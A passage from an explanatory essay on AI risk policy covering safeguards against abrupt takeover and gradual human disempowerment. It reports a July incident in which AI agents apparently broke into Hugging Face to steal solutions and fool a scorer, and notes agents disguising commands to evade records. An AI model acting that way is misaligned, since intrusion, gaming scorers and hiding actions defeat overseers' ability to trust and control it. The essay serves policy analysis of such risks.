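Kasirzadeh recommends different safeguards for her two pathways and would run both sets at once. For decisive risks, she proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

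The July incident supports combining central inspection with outside monitoring. A central inspector with access to OpenAI's systems might have found the agents' messages before the attack. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion from outside while OpenAI was unaware of it, and independent researchers later uncovered the misuse of a German programming wiki. Each outsider saw only one part of the problem, so somebody also had to connect the parts.

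METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to the article, the agents broke in to steal solutions, which Cotra also believed before the investigation. Guarding the answers more closely would have been a poor remedy for agents that were mainly trying to fool the scorer.

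Gradual disempowerment is harder to regulate because every system may be working as intended. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it in culture and politics as well as the economy. For example, they suggest tracking the share of popular content that AI creates, and using the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

They also suggest limiting AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each one gives up some of the benefits of AI, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. For the longer term, they want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that can argue for people's interests as quickly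 as other AI systems act.

A policy can improve one indicator while making the underlying problem worse. If a government taxed automated firms and paid everyone an income, consumer spending would recover, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Sahoo would accept some inefficiency to prevent this. His proposals include protected budgets for institutions that work on slow problems, a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster, and barriers that keep economic power from turning into political power. Such rules would face the same competitive pressure as other limits on AI, so they would probably need international agreement.

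### Acting before the evidence is clear

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies on a gradual path. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh says the same about the warning signs of a collapse. Sahoo argues that disempowerment would be irreversible by the time it became visible. That is too strong as a general claim, because part of a loss can be visible before the rest happens. How much time remains to respond depends on how sensitive the measurements are.

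In the earlier calculation, where losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other, people keep at least half of today's influence for about 16 years. Suppose they can reverse the process only during that time. An indicator that reveals the loss once it reaches 20% does so after about eight years, which leaves more than eight years to respond. An indicator that reveals it only at 40% leaves less than three. If a new law takes five years to pass and enforce, only the first warning comes in time.

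More sensitive indicators also give more false alarms. A government that restricted AI whenever labour's share of income fell would have done so in the 2000s, long before AI could replace most office workers. Early signs therefore justify cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as keeping enough trained staff to run hospitals and power grids without AI. Costlier restrictions need stronger evidence, and a government could decide in advance what evidence would be enough, while it still had the power to act.

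For an abrupt takeover, the equivalent is an agreement to halt training or deployment automatically after certain incidents. Such a rule would need records that the AI systems can't alter. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran.
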